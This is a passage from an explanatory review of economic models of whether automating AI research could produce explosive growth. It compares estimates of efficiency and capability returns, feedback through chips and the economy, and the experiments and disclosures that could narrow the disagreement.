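Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks. It defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

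If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit total research. Suppose AI can do 90% of tasks at unlimited speed, and people all work on the other 10%. If no task can make up for another, total research can rise at most tenfold. With the moderate substitution that Tadepalli assumes (a σ of 0.61, here between tasks), the limit is about 370-fold.

If only capability improves, AI can attempt more kinds of work, but the same computing power has to be spread across all of them, much as a fixed number of researchers would have to divide their time among more duties.

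Each condition has its own version of r. Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that, in natural logarithms, efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and research effort by 0.86, which gives returns of 1.07, just above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure because there is no complete public list of research tasks. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After adjusting for substitution between tasks, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45.

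Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of them and capability returns in 85%, but both were above 1 in only 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. A firmer result is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, with lower returns than capability in 80% of the simulations.

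The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the true values of the other five inputs combined would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four very different estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. That estimate alone would give returns of about 1.4. A sixth goes to the part of past training gains that, according to Gundlach and colleagues, does not depend on scale. That estimate alone would give returns of about 0.1. One reason to give the low figure more weight is that gains that appear only at larger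 scale would stop if hardware were fixed. But that figure is based on the cost of training models, while Tadepalli's model depends on the cost of running them.

The capability estimate rests on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If the fit also includes tasks of one to four hours, returns drop from 3.45 to about 1.4, still above the threshold. The model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, a need that could make an explosion harder. It also never allows research to become fully automated, and it treats superhuman judgement about what to study as just another gain in efficiency. These last two choices could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

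### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

A software feedback loop that would die out by itself may continue if it also improves other technologies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research and automation in one field make research in other fields more productive. It also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

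A simplified example with software and chips shows how this can happen. Suppose λ is 0.6 in both fields. Software has a β of 0.8, so its r is 0.75 and its own loop fades. Chips have a β of 0.12, so their r is 5. The amount of AI labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip power. AI does all the software research but has a weight of only 5% in chip research, so doubling AI labour raises effort on chips by 3.5%.

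If chips improve by 1% a year and software by 3%, AI labour grows by 4%, which is exactly enough to keep both fields growing at those rates without more people. If the weight is above 5%, growth accelerates. Because chips have high returns, a small contribution from AI can sustain a software loop that would otherwise fade.

The example assumes that better chips come into use at once. Companies have to build factories and data centres first, so this kind of explosion would probably start more slowly than one driven by software alone. But it would relieve the shortage of computing power that might stop a software explosion.

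In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. (This 5% is unrelated to the 5% in the example.) They found that tasks resistant to automation do not prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. They based the simulation on trends in AI progress but describe it as simple, so the six-year figure is less informative than the finding that a little automation in other sectors can matter so much.

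### One estimate under different assumptions

These models differ more in how they assume research is structured than in the measured returns they use. The table below starts from the averages Chan and colleagues used (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Change in the growth rate for each doubling of software quality |
|---|---|
| AI labour doubles too, and nothing else limits research | +31% |
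| Computing power also rises by 10% | +50% |
| The number of agents that can usefully work together rises by only 50% | −12% |
| Fixed computing power has two thirds of the weight in research | −31% |
| Half of past software progress depended on growing scale | −35% |
| Extra AI labour achieves nothing without more experiments | −50% |

Any one of the four limits turns acceleration into a slowdown, because the estimated r is not far above 1. More precise data on past progress would not settle whether progress will accelerate if forecasters still disagreed about these limits. The limits can also add up, so if computing power constrains experiments and agents duplicate each other's work, progress slows more sharply than it would under either limit alone.

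Even where the table shows a negative number, AI progress could at first speed up. Automation could cause a jump, and the slowdown would then start from a much higher speed than today's, as in the example with a 32-fold ceiling. People who expect several years of progress in one year and people who expect the loop to fade may therefore both be right.

The most doubtful assumption behind the +31% is that computing power for experiments won't matter. Companies already spend a large share of their research budgets on it, and much past software progress seems to have depended on growing scale. But the case for a hard limit is also weak, since it depends heavily on Whitfill and Wu's assumption about research computing. If hardware stays fixed, the evidence supports a substantial burst of progress better than acceleration that lasts for years. Sustained acceleration is considerably more plausible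 if hardware improves too.

### Measurements that would narrow the disagreement

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of nanoGPT, and a fixed period to work on it. All the groups would start from the same program, so differences in their progress would come from their size. If ten times as many agents made four times as much progress, λ would be about 0.6. The test would have to be short, because in a longer one the larger groups would reach the harder improvements first, and the added difficulty would slow them in a way that looked like duplicated work.

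Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit on parallel work can rise. To estimate β, researchers could then give a group of the same size a program that was already twice as fast. If β were 0.5, the group's percentage gain per day would be 29% lower. These values would apply only to nanoGPT, but they would come from a controlled comparison, unlike every estimate of r in the earlier table.

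Researchers could also use the existing nanoGPT records to study how much of the work has to happen in sequence, by testing which of the 77 improvements would have worked without the earlier ones. Agents could in principle have found independent improvements at the same time, but a chain of six improvements takes at least six rounds if each works only after the one before it.

Ho and Whitfill suggest measuring the importance of computing power by randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Another useful experiment would test the same set of ideas at several scales to find out how often a small run predicts the result of a large one. The largest tests would cost as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run them.

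For Tadepalli's model, the most valuable measurement is how fast the computing power needed to run leading AI systems at a fixed level of performance falls. Public prices are a poor guide to this because they also reflect better hardware and changes in profit margins. Forecasters would need companies to report how much computing power their models use on a fixed set of research tasks.

Choosing the wrong measure of ability could create a false alarm. Ord points out that a system's average time between mistakes goes to infinity as its reliability approaches 100%. METR's time horizon behaves similarly, so it could shoot up when AI becomes perfectly reliable at one kind of computer work, even if its other abilities hardly change.

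Much of the other evidence exists only inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of research contributions come from AI. Ord suggests adding the generation time for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Current reporting laws either do not adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify which figures companies must disclose.
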